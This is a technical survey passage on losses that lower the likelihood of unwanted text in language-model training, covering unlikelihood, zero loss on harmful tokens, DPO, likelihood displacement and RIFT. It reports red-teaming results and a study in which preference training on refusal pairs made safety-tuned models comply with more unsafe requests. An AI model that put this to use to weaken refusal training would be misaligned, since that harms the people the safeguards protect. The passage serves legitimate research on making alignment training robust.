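Unlikelihood's results varied the most between tasks. In red-teaming, another language model searched over ten rounds for prompts that provoke bad output. The unlikelihood model was by far the most robust on toxicity. The most effective prompts had average toxicity scores of 0.96 against plain training, 0.16 against conditional training and about 0.008 against unlikelihood. On personal information, however, the unlikelihood model was the least robust of all, including the plain one. Unlikelihood's toxicity model also had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and its code model solved the fewest programming problems in HumanEval. RWR and AWR matched or beat conditional training on HumanEval.

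Part of this follows from how the method labels text. It penalises every token in a bad segment, including the commas. Suppose some token always comes next in a given context, a share b of those occurrences are in bad segments, and the context doesn't reveal which. The loss is then lowest at

p = (1 - b) / (1 - b + αb)

With α = 1, the optimal probability is 1 - b. If a fifth of the occurrences are in bad segments, the model minimizes its loss by giving a token that the context fully determines a probability of 0.8 and spreading the other 0.2 over wrong tokens. RWR doesn't have this problem, because log-loss with any positive weights has its minimum at p = 1.

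The settings suggest that b was large. The toxicity threshold is listed as 0.00078. No reward is above zero, so this must be a toxicity probability, which is the reward with its sign flipped. Some sentences therefore counted as bad even though Detoxify gave them less than a 0.1% probability of being toxic. For code, a single style violation made the whole line count as bad, and tuning selected α = 0.01. At that setting, the best p is 0.99 even if half of the lines are bad.

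The failure on personal information may have a different cause. Penalties on a swear word add up because it is the same token each time, whereas the digits in phone numbers vary. Penalising a 7 lowers its probability and raises the probabilities of the other digits, so the model is about as likely as before to write some phone number.

Korbak and colleagues tried several settings of t, α and β and chose the best by misalignment score and KL from GPT-3. Their published ablation varies only the threshold t in conditional training and filtering, so how sensitive RWR and AWR are to β remains an open question. They also tested delaying feedback. On personal information, conditional training reached a score of 0.0013 when used from the start and 0.0018 when it began halfway through training. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined similar harmfulness tags with filtering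 and synthetic safety data, which together cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

### Zero loss on harmful tokens

Later work has mostly moved from whole segments to smaller spans and single tokens, and it often multiplies the loss on harmful tokens by zero. A harmful token then stays in the context but contributes no gradient of its own, so the model isn't trained to write it or to avoid it.

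Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, compared zero loss with unlikelihood on harmful tokens. They reran the last 4 billion tokens of training for OLMo 1B, an open model, after replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Their formula sets the custom "loss" for harmful tokens to log(1 - p), which is negative, but a minus sign in front of the whole sum turns it into the standard unlikelihood loss.

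Both versions kept toxic output well below that of a model trained normally on the same documents, and a simple classifier could detect toxicity from their internal states more accurately. On general text, perplexity was about 10.8 for every method. On non-toxic Reddit text, it was 17.1 with zero loss and 17.9 with unlikelihood. The penalised tokens made up less than 1% of the data, so the model became worse only at harmless text that resembles the toxic text. Penalising the "possibly toxic" sentences as well degraded the model slightly, so the team applied unlikelihood only to the clearest cases and zero loss to both groups.

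A second experiment fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the harmful tokens.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Log-loss on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Zero loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Zero loss accounts for almost all of the effect here. The model learns to start its answers with "she" or "he", which leaves little probability for a name because softmax probabilities sum to one. The explicit penalty adds 2.6 percentage points.

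Zero loss has a weakness, though, because the tokens stay in the model's input. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They gave medical tokens zero loss and, for some models, also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. With replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. When they dropped whole documents instead, the equivalent was about a 30th of the compute. When they fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the one trained with placeholders needed roughly four times as much text as the one trained with zero loss alone to catch up with an unfiltered model.

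### A negative loss in pretraining

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, by contrast, trained with a loss that goes negative. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training token contributes to a behaviour, to find the 2% of tokens most responsible for toxic output. On these tokens the loss is λ × log p, which has no lower bound, and the multiplier λ stays constant. Ordinary tokens keep their log-loss.

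The comparison of settings used Pythia-410M, trained for four passes over a billion tokens. Toxicity here is the highest score among 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Loss on toxic tokens | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss (plain training) | 0.57 | 20.8 |
| Zero (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 20.8 |
| log p (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 21.9 |
| λ = 1.5 or 2 | above 0.80 | |

At λ = 1, the penalty worked better than zero loss, with a modest increase in perplexity. Above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly. Even at λ = 1, penalising 2.5% of tokens instead of 2% raised perplexity to 26.3. Perplexity also increased more for larger models, from 18.7 to 22.2 for Pythia-1B and from 17.8 to 23.0 for Llama-3.2-1B. Coalson and colleagues attributed this to limited training data. When they used the same loss only to fine-tune already trained models, perplexity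 hardly changed.

The certain token from the unlikelihood example helps explain why λ matters so much. If a share b of its occurrences carry the penalty, its total loss is proportional to (1 - b - λb) × (-log p). The best p is 1 if b is below 1 / (1 + λ), but above that threshold the loss falls without limit as p goes to 0. Unlikelihood would instead settle on a value between 0 and 1. The threshold is one half at λ = 1 and one third at λ = 2, so a stronger penalty pushes the probability of more ordinary tokens in toxic passages toward 0.

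The overall training loss can stay positive even when some per-example losses are negative. A perplexity of 21.9 corresponds to an average log-loss of about 3.1 on ordinary tokens, which make up 98% of the text. At λ = 1, the total would be negative only if the average log p of the penalised 2% fell to about -150.

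## Lowering the log-likelihood of dispreferred answers

In preference training, each prompt comes with two answers, and a person or a scoring model has marked one as better. The simplest way to use such a pair is to raise the log-likelihood of the preferred answer and lower that of the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this as a baseline with the loss

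loss = -log p(preferred) + α × log p(dispreferred)

This is the baseline they call "Unlikelihood". Its second term is negated log-likelihood, so the total has no floor, whatever the value of α.

A small α slows the drift but never stops it. If both answers are single tokens, one step raises the good token's logit by 1 - (1 - α) × (its probability) and lowers the bad token's by α + (1 - α) × (its probability), in units of the learning rate. Once the good token is nearly certain and the bad one nearly impossible, both logits keep moving by α per step. At α = 0.05, that is a twentieth of the speed at α = 1.

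Rafailov and colleagues fully tested the baseline only on a sentiment task, in which GPT-2 large continued the opening words of a film review and a classifier scored how positive the result was. They tried α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and measured reward and KL from the starting model every 100 steps. Their own method, DPO, earned the highest reward at every level of KL.

Rafailov and colleagues left the unlikelihood baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its answers there were mostly meaningless. Asked to summarise a Reddit post about unanswered text messages, the model wrote "girl" followed by a long run of "when". They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so greedy decoding can't be the cause. They attribute the failure to "unconstrained likelihood minimization". The paper shows two such samples and no measurements, but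 the explanation is consistent with how the loss changes the logits. After the first token where the two answers differ, the loss only lowers token probabilities in the dispreferred answer's contexts, which moves probability to whichever token is already most likely.

### Negative training in dialogue

Negated log-likelihood had worked better in an earlier study that limited it in other ways. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) wanted to stop small recurrent dialogue models from producing hostile replies. They wrote a list of 500 hostile sentences and used a search algorithm to find inputs that made the model likely to produce each one. A sentence counted as a hit if its words, judged by either their average or the least likely one, were more probable than an average word in ordinary replies. While the sentence remained a hit, they alternated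 a step that lowered its log-likelihood with a step of ordinary log-loss on real dialogue. The loss has no lower bound, but stopping once the sentence was no longer a hit limited how far it could fall.

| Dialogue data | Hits, training list | Hits, unseen list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 59.5 → 60.4 |
| Switchboard | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 42.8 → 42.9 |
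| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 70.8 → 77.9 |

The unseen list held similar sentences that the training never penalised. Adding 2,000 paraphrases to the training list cut hits on the unseen list further, to 0%, 2.6% and 6%.

The method also sometimes lowered the probability of common words in ordinary text, because words such as "you" and "are" appear in many hostile sentences. This happened especially when the log-loss had a small weight. He and Glass therefore exempted six frequent words and the end-of-sentence token, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" was penalised. Correct commas in penalised mathematics solutions present the same problem.

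A second experiment penalised dull replies such as "i don't know" whenever they made up more than a set share of the model's recent output. Because the end-of-sentence token occurs in every reply, it lost so much probability that the model began to ramble ungrammatically. Cutting the token's penalty to a tenth fixed this, while removing it made replies extremely short. On Switchboard, the most frequent reply then fell from 37.4% of all replies to 9.8%, and perplexity rose from 42.8 to 44.3.

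The replies in this experiment were sampled from the current model, which helps explain why training stayed stable. A reply with probability p makes up only a fraction p of the samples, so the average update against it shrinks as it becomes rarer, even though the update from each sample does not.

### A direct comparison with the unlikelihood loss

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, compared log p with the true unlikelihood loss on the same data. They used Google's 220-million-parameter T5 model to summarise articles and reply to online comments. An automatic check found invented details in 21% of the summaries, and a classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of the replies. They flagged the offending tokens in the model's own output and then trained on that output, with ordinary log-loss on the unflagged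 tokens and one of the two penalties on the flagged ones.

They object that log p, which has no floor, can outweigh the log-loss, and that neither penalty specifies where the removed probability should go.

The alternative, targeted negative training, specifies a target distribution at every position. At a flagged position, the target is the original model's distribution with the bad token removed and the rest rescaled. For example, if tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and B is flagged, their target probabilities are 0.875, 0 and 0.125. At unflagged positions, the target is the original distribution. The loss is the KL divergence between target and model, which is never negative.

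At a flagged position, this KL, taken from target to model, is exactly the sum of the unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p), and the KL between the original and current proportions of the remaining tokens. The second term and its gradient are both zero at the start, so the first step is the same as an unlikelihood step. Later steps differ because the second term raises C again relative to A if C has dropped below a seventh of A's probability.

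The next table compares settings that removed at least three quarters of the unwanted output. BLEU measures overlap with the original model's text, and the last two columns count obvious errors in the output.

| Task and penalty | Unwanted output | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Summaries: log p | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
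| Summaries: unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Summaries: targeted | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Replies: original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Replies: log p | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Replies: unlikelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Replies: targeted | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

With log p, word repeats rose about 17-fold on summaries and 18-fold on replies (the paper's text gives 38-fold for replies, which doesn't match its table). On replies, this happened even at α = 0.01. Unlikelihood, whose loss has a floor, produced far fewer repeats but put "??" into 5.4% of the replies, so the floor didn't prevent every kind of damage.

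The targeted loss had a clear advantage for replies but only a small one for summaries, where its output was no closer to the original than unlikelihood's. On the larger 1-billion-parameter PaLM 2, it gave the better trade-off only up to about a 50% reduction in invented details. Beyond that, the older losses stayed closer to the original text but introduced many more errors.

Neither of the older penalties worked on its own. When Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi dropped the log-loss on unflagged tokens, the model produced only disfluent text after a few training steps.

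### The DPO loss

Like the "Unlikelihood" baseline at α = 1, DPO raises the log-likelihood of preferred answers and lowers that of dispreferred answers, but it scales the gradient. Its derivation starts from standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model.

1. The best model for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r / β). This is the same factor that reward-weighted regression uses as a weight.
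2. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(p / p_ref) + β log Z, where p_ref is the reference probability and Z depends only on the prompt.
3. The Bradley-Terry model of preferences says that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(-u)). Both answers have the same Z, so it cancels.
4. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the human choice.

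With w for the preferred answer and l for the dispreferred one, the result is

u = β × [log(p_w / p_ref,w) - log(p_l / p_ref,l)]

loss = -log σ(u) = log(1 + exp(-u))

The loss on a pair is always above zero. It is log 2, or 0.693, at the start, when the model equals the reference and u is 0, and it approaches zero as the margin u grows. The gradient multiplier on the dispreferred answer is m = β × σ(-u), and on the preferred answer it is -m. At the common setting β = 0.1 the values are:

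| Growth of log(p_w / p_l) since the start | Margin u | Loss | Multiplier m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 |

The push fades slowly as the dispreferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's probability stays fixed, m eventually becomes proportional to p_l raised to the power β. At β = 0.1, the dispreferred answer's probability must then fall a thousandfold to halve the push. Under the unlikelihood loss, halving a rare token's probability is enough to halve the push.

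A decomposition by Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, makes the link to the baseline exact. For a single pair it reads

loss = -u/2 + log cosh(u/2) + log 2

Apart from a constant, the first term is the "Unlikelihood" baseline with α = 1, multiplied by β/2. It falls without limit as the margin grows. The second term penalises large margins in either direction and eventually grows as fast as the first one falls, which gives the sum its floor. In summarisation, where the baseline produced strings of "when", DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. (Negative preference optimization, an unlearning method, keeps only the dispreferred half of the DPO loss.)

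Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, describe a case where the scaling has little effect. Mathematics data often contain pairs that differ in one token, such as "3 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 5 = 7". If the model gives the 8 a probability of 0.8 and the 7 a probability of 0.05, the log-ratio is only 2.77. If the reference model rated the two digits equally, u is 0.277 at β = 0.1, and the push is still 86% of its initial strength although the model has clearly learned the difference. A larger β would weaken the push on this pair but could leave the model undertrained on pairs that differ more.

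Their explanation of why the plain baseline collapses is less convincing. They describe a feedback loop in which each drop in p speeds up the next, but for a token that starts at p = 0.5, the push on the logit can at most double. The baseline collapses because that push doesn't fade as p falls.

### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-likelihoods. If the preferred answer's log-likelihood rises by 10 and the dispreferred answer's falls by 40, the margin u is 5 at β = 0.1, and the loss is 0.0067. The loss is the same if they fall by 30 and 80 respectively. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. They add that once the difference is large enough, no incentive remains to raise either log-likelihood again.

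The problem can show up in a training log's implicit rewards, though not in its loss. Along with the loss, the reference code for DPO returns an implicit reward for each answer, β × log(p / p_ref). Training is meant to make this reward negative for the dispreferred answer. A negative reward for the preferred answer means that its probability is now lower under the model than under the reference model. *ACPO* (2026) tracked these rewards for models that handle images and text. Under standard DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose briefly and then declined markedly after step 1,000, while the gap between the two answers' rewards persisted.

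Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called the effect likelihood displacement and asked which answers gain the lost probability. They called it benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To study it in the simplest setting, they trained models to agree or disagree with a statement in one token, first with log-loss on the preferred token and then with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

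| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Probability of preferred | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The preferred token's probability shouldn't fall, because in a single context the update raises that token's logit, lowers the dispreferred token's logit by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged.

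This happens because of how a model computes logits. A token's logit is the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the context, and the token's output vector. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the output vector of "No" minus the output vector of "Never", which changes every token's logit according to how well its output vector aligns with that direction.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for emphasis, with output vectors (2, 0) for No, (3, 1) for Never and (-2, 0) for Yes. No minus Never is (-1, -1). Adding this to the hidden vector changes the logits by -2 for No, -4 for Never and +2 for Yes. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, they become 0.128, 0.002 and 0.870. The odds of No against Never have improved by a factor of 7.4, as the loss demands, and the model now says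 Yes. The two negative words share a direction, and subtracting one from the other leaves little of it, or even reverses it. (The example holds the output vectors fixed. Training also changes those, which works in favour of No.)

### Models that stop refusing

The same thing can happen to whole answers. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two answers from the model, had a judge model label each as a refusal or not, and marked the refusal as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose the better answer.

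On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop isn't the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. These pairs are like "No" and "Never", but longer. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of the other, because the two have much in common, and some of the lost probability goes to answers that comply with the prompt.

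To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred answer. Then

CHES = (inner product of H_w and H_l) - (inner product of H_w with itself)

A high score means the two answers look alike to the model. The formula comes from an analysis of how the preferred answer's log-likelihood changes during training, with several coefficients set to 1. The researchers tested it on general preference data by training on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score ranking. The higher the score, the more likelihood the preferred answers lost, without exception, and on the lowest-scoring pairs they gained likelihood. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed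 as a warning sign, predicted almost none of this change.

The raw score is biased towards pairs with a long dispreferred answer, so they normalised it by length for filtering. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained again. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Adding ordinary log-loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again.

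The finding is about one kind of data, in which a model is already good at a task and mostly produces two acceptable answers. Because DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different explanation, which concerns DPO on answers that the model didn't write itself. Running DPO on these answers for too long makes even the desired ones less likely, which they attribute to the squeezing effect.

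Penalising a dispreferred answer can also make the preferred answer less likely. When the penalised token is already rare, only tokens with a probability above S, the sum of the squared probabilities, gain probability. If the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.9, S is at least 0.81. A token from a preferred answer that somebody else wrote might have a probability of 0.05 at that position, so it loses probability too. The upward push on the preferred answer may not cancel this loss, because the two answers have different contexts after they diverge, and the downward push in one set of contexts affects the other through the shared weights. The model's own most likely continuation, which neither answer contains, gains probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may also be why models repeat simple phrases after such training.

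*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that squeezing begins when the dispreferred answer is an "easy negative", one that the model already rejects. The loss is small by then, but DPO's scaling doesn't shrink the gradient enough to prevent this, which agrees with the slow fading in the table above. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points instead to spillover between answers with related meanings, which is closer to the account by Razin and colleagues. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the likelihood of correct answers can also fall.

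The evidence favours different mechanisms in different settings. Squeezing should be worst on answers from sources other than the model, but in the refusal experiment the damage came from answers that the model had just written. When Razin and colleagues trained on answers from a range of other models, with clearer differences between good and bad, the preferred answers gained likelihood. The similarity between preferred and dispreferred answers mattered more there than where the answers came from. Squeezing remains a good explanation for long runs on fixed data, where the dispreferred answers become ever less likely and the loss still pushes them down. Underdetermination explains why the loss permits either process, but it doesn't predict which answers will gain likelihood.

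Tuan and Wang reach a similar conclusion with a rougher argument. They find that where both answers contain the same token at the same position, DPO lowers that token's probability once the preferred answer is the more likely one. They assume that the probabilities of the two answers, rather than their logarithms, have equal gradients. Their finding can't hold for a shared opening, where the upward and downward pushes on each token's probability cancel exactly.

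### Remedies

Most remedies add a term that depends on the absolute likelihood of an answer. The oldest is ordinary log-loss on the preferred answer. Mao and colleagues note that it stops the collapse on mathematics data, but that models trained with it do poorly on popular chat benchmarks.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) adds two terms to this log-loss. The first grows steeply as a token in the dispreferred answer becomes improbable, which pushes the token's probability back up. At the paper's settings, it adds about 2 to the loss for a token at p = 0.01 and about 56 at p = 0.000001, before averaging over tokens. The second is a margin term that becomes exactly zero once the preferred answer's log-likelihood is 1.5 above the other's. At that difference, DPO with β = 0.1 would still push the two apart at more than 90% of its initial strength if the reference model assigned both answers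 the same likelihood. None of the three terms can be negative. Afanasyev and Iov report better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, although they ran DPO at only one value of β.

Mao and colleagues drop the pairs. For a token in a dispreferred answer with reference probability r and current probability p below r, the push on its logit is p × (1 - r) / r, divided by the answer's length. Before that division, the push starts at 1 - r and shrinks in proportion to p, so a correct comma with r = 0.999 gets a push of at most 0.001. The loss is negative on every dispreferred answer because it is a cross-entropy with its sign flipped, but for a given r it is bounded below. On models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the method did about as well as DPO on two instruction-following benchmarks and reduced performance less on four reasoning benchmarks.

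Tuan and Wang add a penalty to DPO equal to the geometric mean of a bad answer's token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding both this penalty and a log-loss on good answers raised the win rate by 18% compared with adding the log-loss alone.

In Guo and colleagues' decomposition, the term that penalises large margins doesn't depend on which answer people preferred, so it can apply beyond the labelled pair. Their remedy extends it to all possible answers. To keep the computation manageable, they treat all unlabelled answers as a single answer whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. Each labelled answer then has a definite probability at the optimum, and shifting both by the same amount changes the loss. In their tests, the method matched or beat DPO. It also worked with single ratings instead of pairs, even when bad examples outnumbered good ones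 by 100 to 1.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for replacements for the KL penalty used to derive DPO, because DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred answers to zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses the refusal failure and proposes testing perturbations instead of following the gradient of the DPO loss. A perturbation counts as favourable if it makes the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, which a larger margin alone doesn't guarantee.

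## Supervised fine-tuning with signed reward weights

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. In mathematics and many other tasks, each answer has a score of its own instead, because a program can check whether the final result is right. The simplest way to train on such scores is to multiply each answer's log-loss by its reward r:

naive loss = -r × log p

The naive loss on an answer is -r × log p, where r is the answer's reward and p is the probability of the whole answer. With r = 1 this is ordinary log-loss. With r = -0.2 it is 0.2 × log p, which is log-loss with its sign flipped and scaled to a fifth. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 1 for correct answers and r = -0.2 for wrong ones, but it rejects the naive loss and replaces the logarithm on wrong answers with a term that has a floor.

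### When the total crosses zero

In a batch of one correct and one wrong answer, each answer's log-loss is the sum of its tokens' log-losses, so values in the tens are normal for a solution of a few hundred tokens.

| Log-loss, correct answer (r = 1) | Log-loss, wrong answer (r = -0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 20 | 60 | 8 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | -20 |
| 60 | 500 | -40 |

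The total reaches zero when the wrong answer's log-loss is five times that of the correct one. Nothing changes in training at that point. The last row is worrying because the correct answer is less likely than at the start, yet the total is the lowest in the table.

The point at which the naive total crosses zero depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues had each model write eight answers per problem. On the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 15,941 correct and 8,059 wrong answers. The naive total would cross zero once the average log-loss of wrong answers was 9.9 times that of correct ones. On the harder NuminaMath problems, the same model produced 11,235 correct and 20,765 wrong answers, and the ratio would be only 2.7.

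The zero point of the rewards also matters. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) changed the rewards for wrong and right answers from 0 and 1 to -1 and 0. If the reward is the weight, correct answers then contribute nothing, and training only lowers the probabilities of wrong ones. Llama and Qwen models trained this way failed to learn. Their average reward in training stayed near -1, and their performance on new problems mostly declined. In the theory of multi-armed bandits, which the paper uses to model fine-tuning, such a shift makes almost no difference.

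### Why the naive loss has no floor

Liu and colleagues prove that a single wrong answer in the data is enough to make the average loss unbounded below. They consider a series of models that give one wrong answer ever smaller probabilities and divide the probability taken from it equally among other tokens. Every other answer in the data therefore keeps a probability above some fixed minimum, so its loss term stays bounded. The chosen answer's term, 0.2 × log p, goes to minus infinity, and so does the average loss. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to produce these probabilities.

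The proof shares out the probability equally, but real gradient descent updates don't. They tend to move it to tokens that are already likely, so correct answers could do worse in practice than in the proof.

The same theorem describes a "gradient explosion". The derivative of the naive loss with respect to p is -r / p, which is 200,000 for r = -0.2 and p = 0.000001. But training changes p through the logits. For a single token, the gradient with respect to its logit is 0.2 × (1 - p), a fifth of the gradient under log p (m = 0.2), and it approaches 0.2 as p approaches 0.

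Liu and colleagues say that the singularity causes numerical overflow, but it shouldn't in ordinary code, which computes log p from the logits and never divides by p. They also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned from good data. This is a danger when the downward push on bad examples doesn't weaken as they become less likely. However, they report no training run with the naive loss, so only the theorem supports their statement that it "inevitably" leads to collapse. Coalson and colleagues trained a usable model with the equivalent of r = -1 on 2% of its tokens, and training became unstable only at larger weights.

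### Replacing the logarithm with the probability

Near p = 1, log p is approximately p - 1. RIFT uses this approximation for wrong answers at every value of p and drops the constant, which gives

loss on a wrong answer = -r × p

Correct answers keep their usual log-loss. For r = -0.2 and a single token, the two versions compare as follows.

| Probability p | Naive loss, 0.2 log p | Its push on the logit | RIFT loss, 0.2p | Its push on the logit |
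|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | -0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.1998 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | -0.139 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | -0.921 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.000001 | -2.763 | 0.2 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is very poor for small p, but they chose it for its gradient. The multiplier is now m = 0.2p, so the push shrinks in proportion to p, as it does for rare tokens under the unlikelihood loss.

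As printed, the new term lies between 0 and |r|, which is 0.2 here, so it is never negative. The paper gives the range as r to 0, which is correct for the version that keeps the constant, -r × (p - 1). Both versions have the same gradients and a lower bound. Two correct implementations of RIFT could therefore log losses of opposite sign on the same wrong answer.

The linear penalty pushes down a token's logit with strength 0.2 × p(1 - p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. It therefore barely changes the logits of confident errors, where p is near 1, although Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that it acts strongly on them. They are right that it acts gently on tokens that are already unlikely. The weak push near p = 1 has a benefit, because most near-certain tokens in a wrong solution are harmless ones such as commas. Liu and colleagues also rejected sigmoid-based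 losses for having regions where the gradient vanishes, although their own loss has such regions too.

They reject the unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p), because it grows without limit as p approaches 1 and often made training diverge. But the push on the bad token's logit is still at most 1, which also applies to the similar warning from Pei and colleagues. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the same limit but attributes the instability to the other tokens, whose logits rise by p_j × p / (1 - p). The fraction grows without limit, but the other tokens share a total probability of 1 - p, so p_j is at most 1 - p and the whole product is at most p. If training did diverge, rounding errors or the strong push on harmless tokens are more likely causes.

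*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compared the linear loss -p with the log-loss -log p on text that a model should imitate. The linear loss fitted the training data better when the model was already strong in the subject, and log-loss did better when the model was weak, because it puts more emphasis on improbable tokens. That emphasis is less useful on wrong answers, where improbable tokens need no further correction.

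### Whole answers or single tokens

In RIFT's formula, p is the probability of a whole answer. If a solution has 400 tokens with a typical probability of 0.9 each, p is 0.9 to the power of 400, or about 5 × 10^-19. The multiplier on the wrong answer would then be about 10^-19, compared with a magnitude of 1 on a correct answer. The penalty would have almost no effect, so RIFT would amount to training on the correct answers alone.

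Liu and colleagues probably computed the penalty per token, but the paper is ambiguous and links to no code that would settle the question. Its formulas use whole answers, and its limitations section says that RIFT treats each sample as a single unit, though this may refer only to the reward. However, the appendix discusses tokens with high or low probability, and the reported trouble with -log(1 - p) also suggests a per-token penalty. For a tiny p, -log(1 - p) and p are almost exactly equal, so if p were the probability of a long answer, one loss could hardly diverge while the other trained well.

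Their second theoretical result, that RIFT maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, does use whole answers. The bound divides the loss by the smallest probability that the original model gives to any answer in the data. For answers like the one above, this puts the bound far below -10^18, while the expected reward itself lies between -0.2 and 1. A bound this loose is no reason to expect good results. (Importance weighting, which divides p by the answer's probability under the model that wrote it, would avoid the tiny numbers.)

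### Results in mathematics

The natural baseline is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which discards the wrong answers and trains on the correct ones with log-loss. It is the same as RIFT with r = 0 for wrong answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight sampled answers per problem.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
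|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

RIFT had the best average every time. It also needs no reference model, which roughly halved peak memory compared with DPO. Its lead over rejection sampling was 11.4 percentage points in the first row but only 1.8 to 3.9 in the others. The large gap in the first row looks like the result of a poor rejection sampling run, since the same model reached 35.9% when it trained on its own correct answers to NuminaMath problems.

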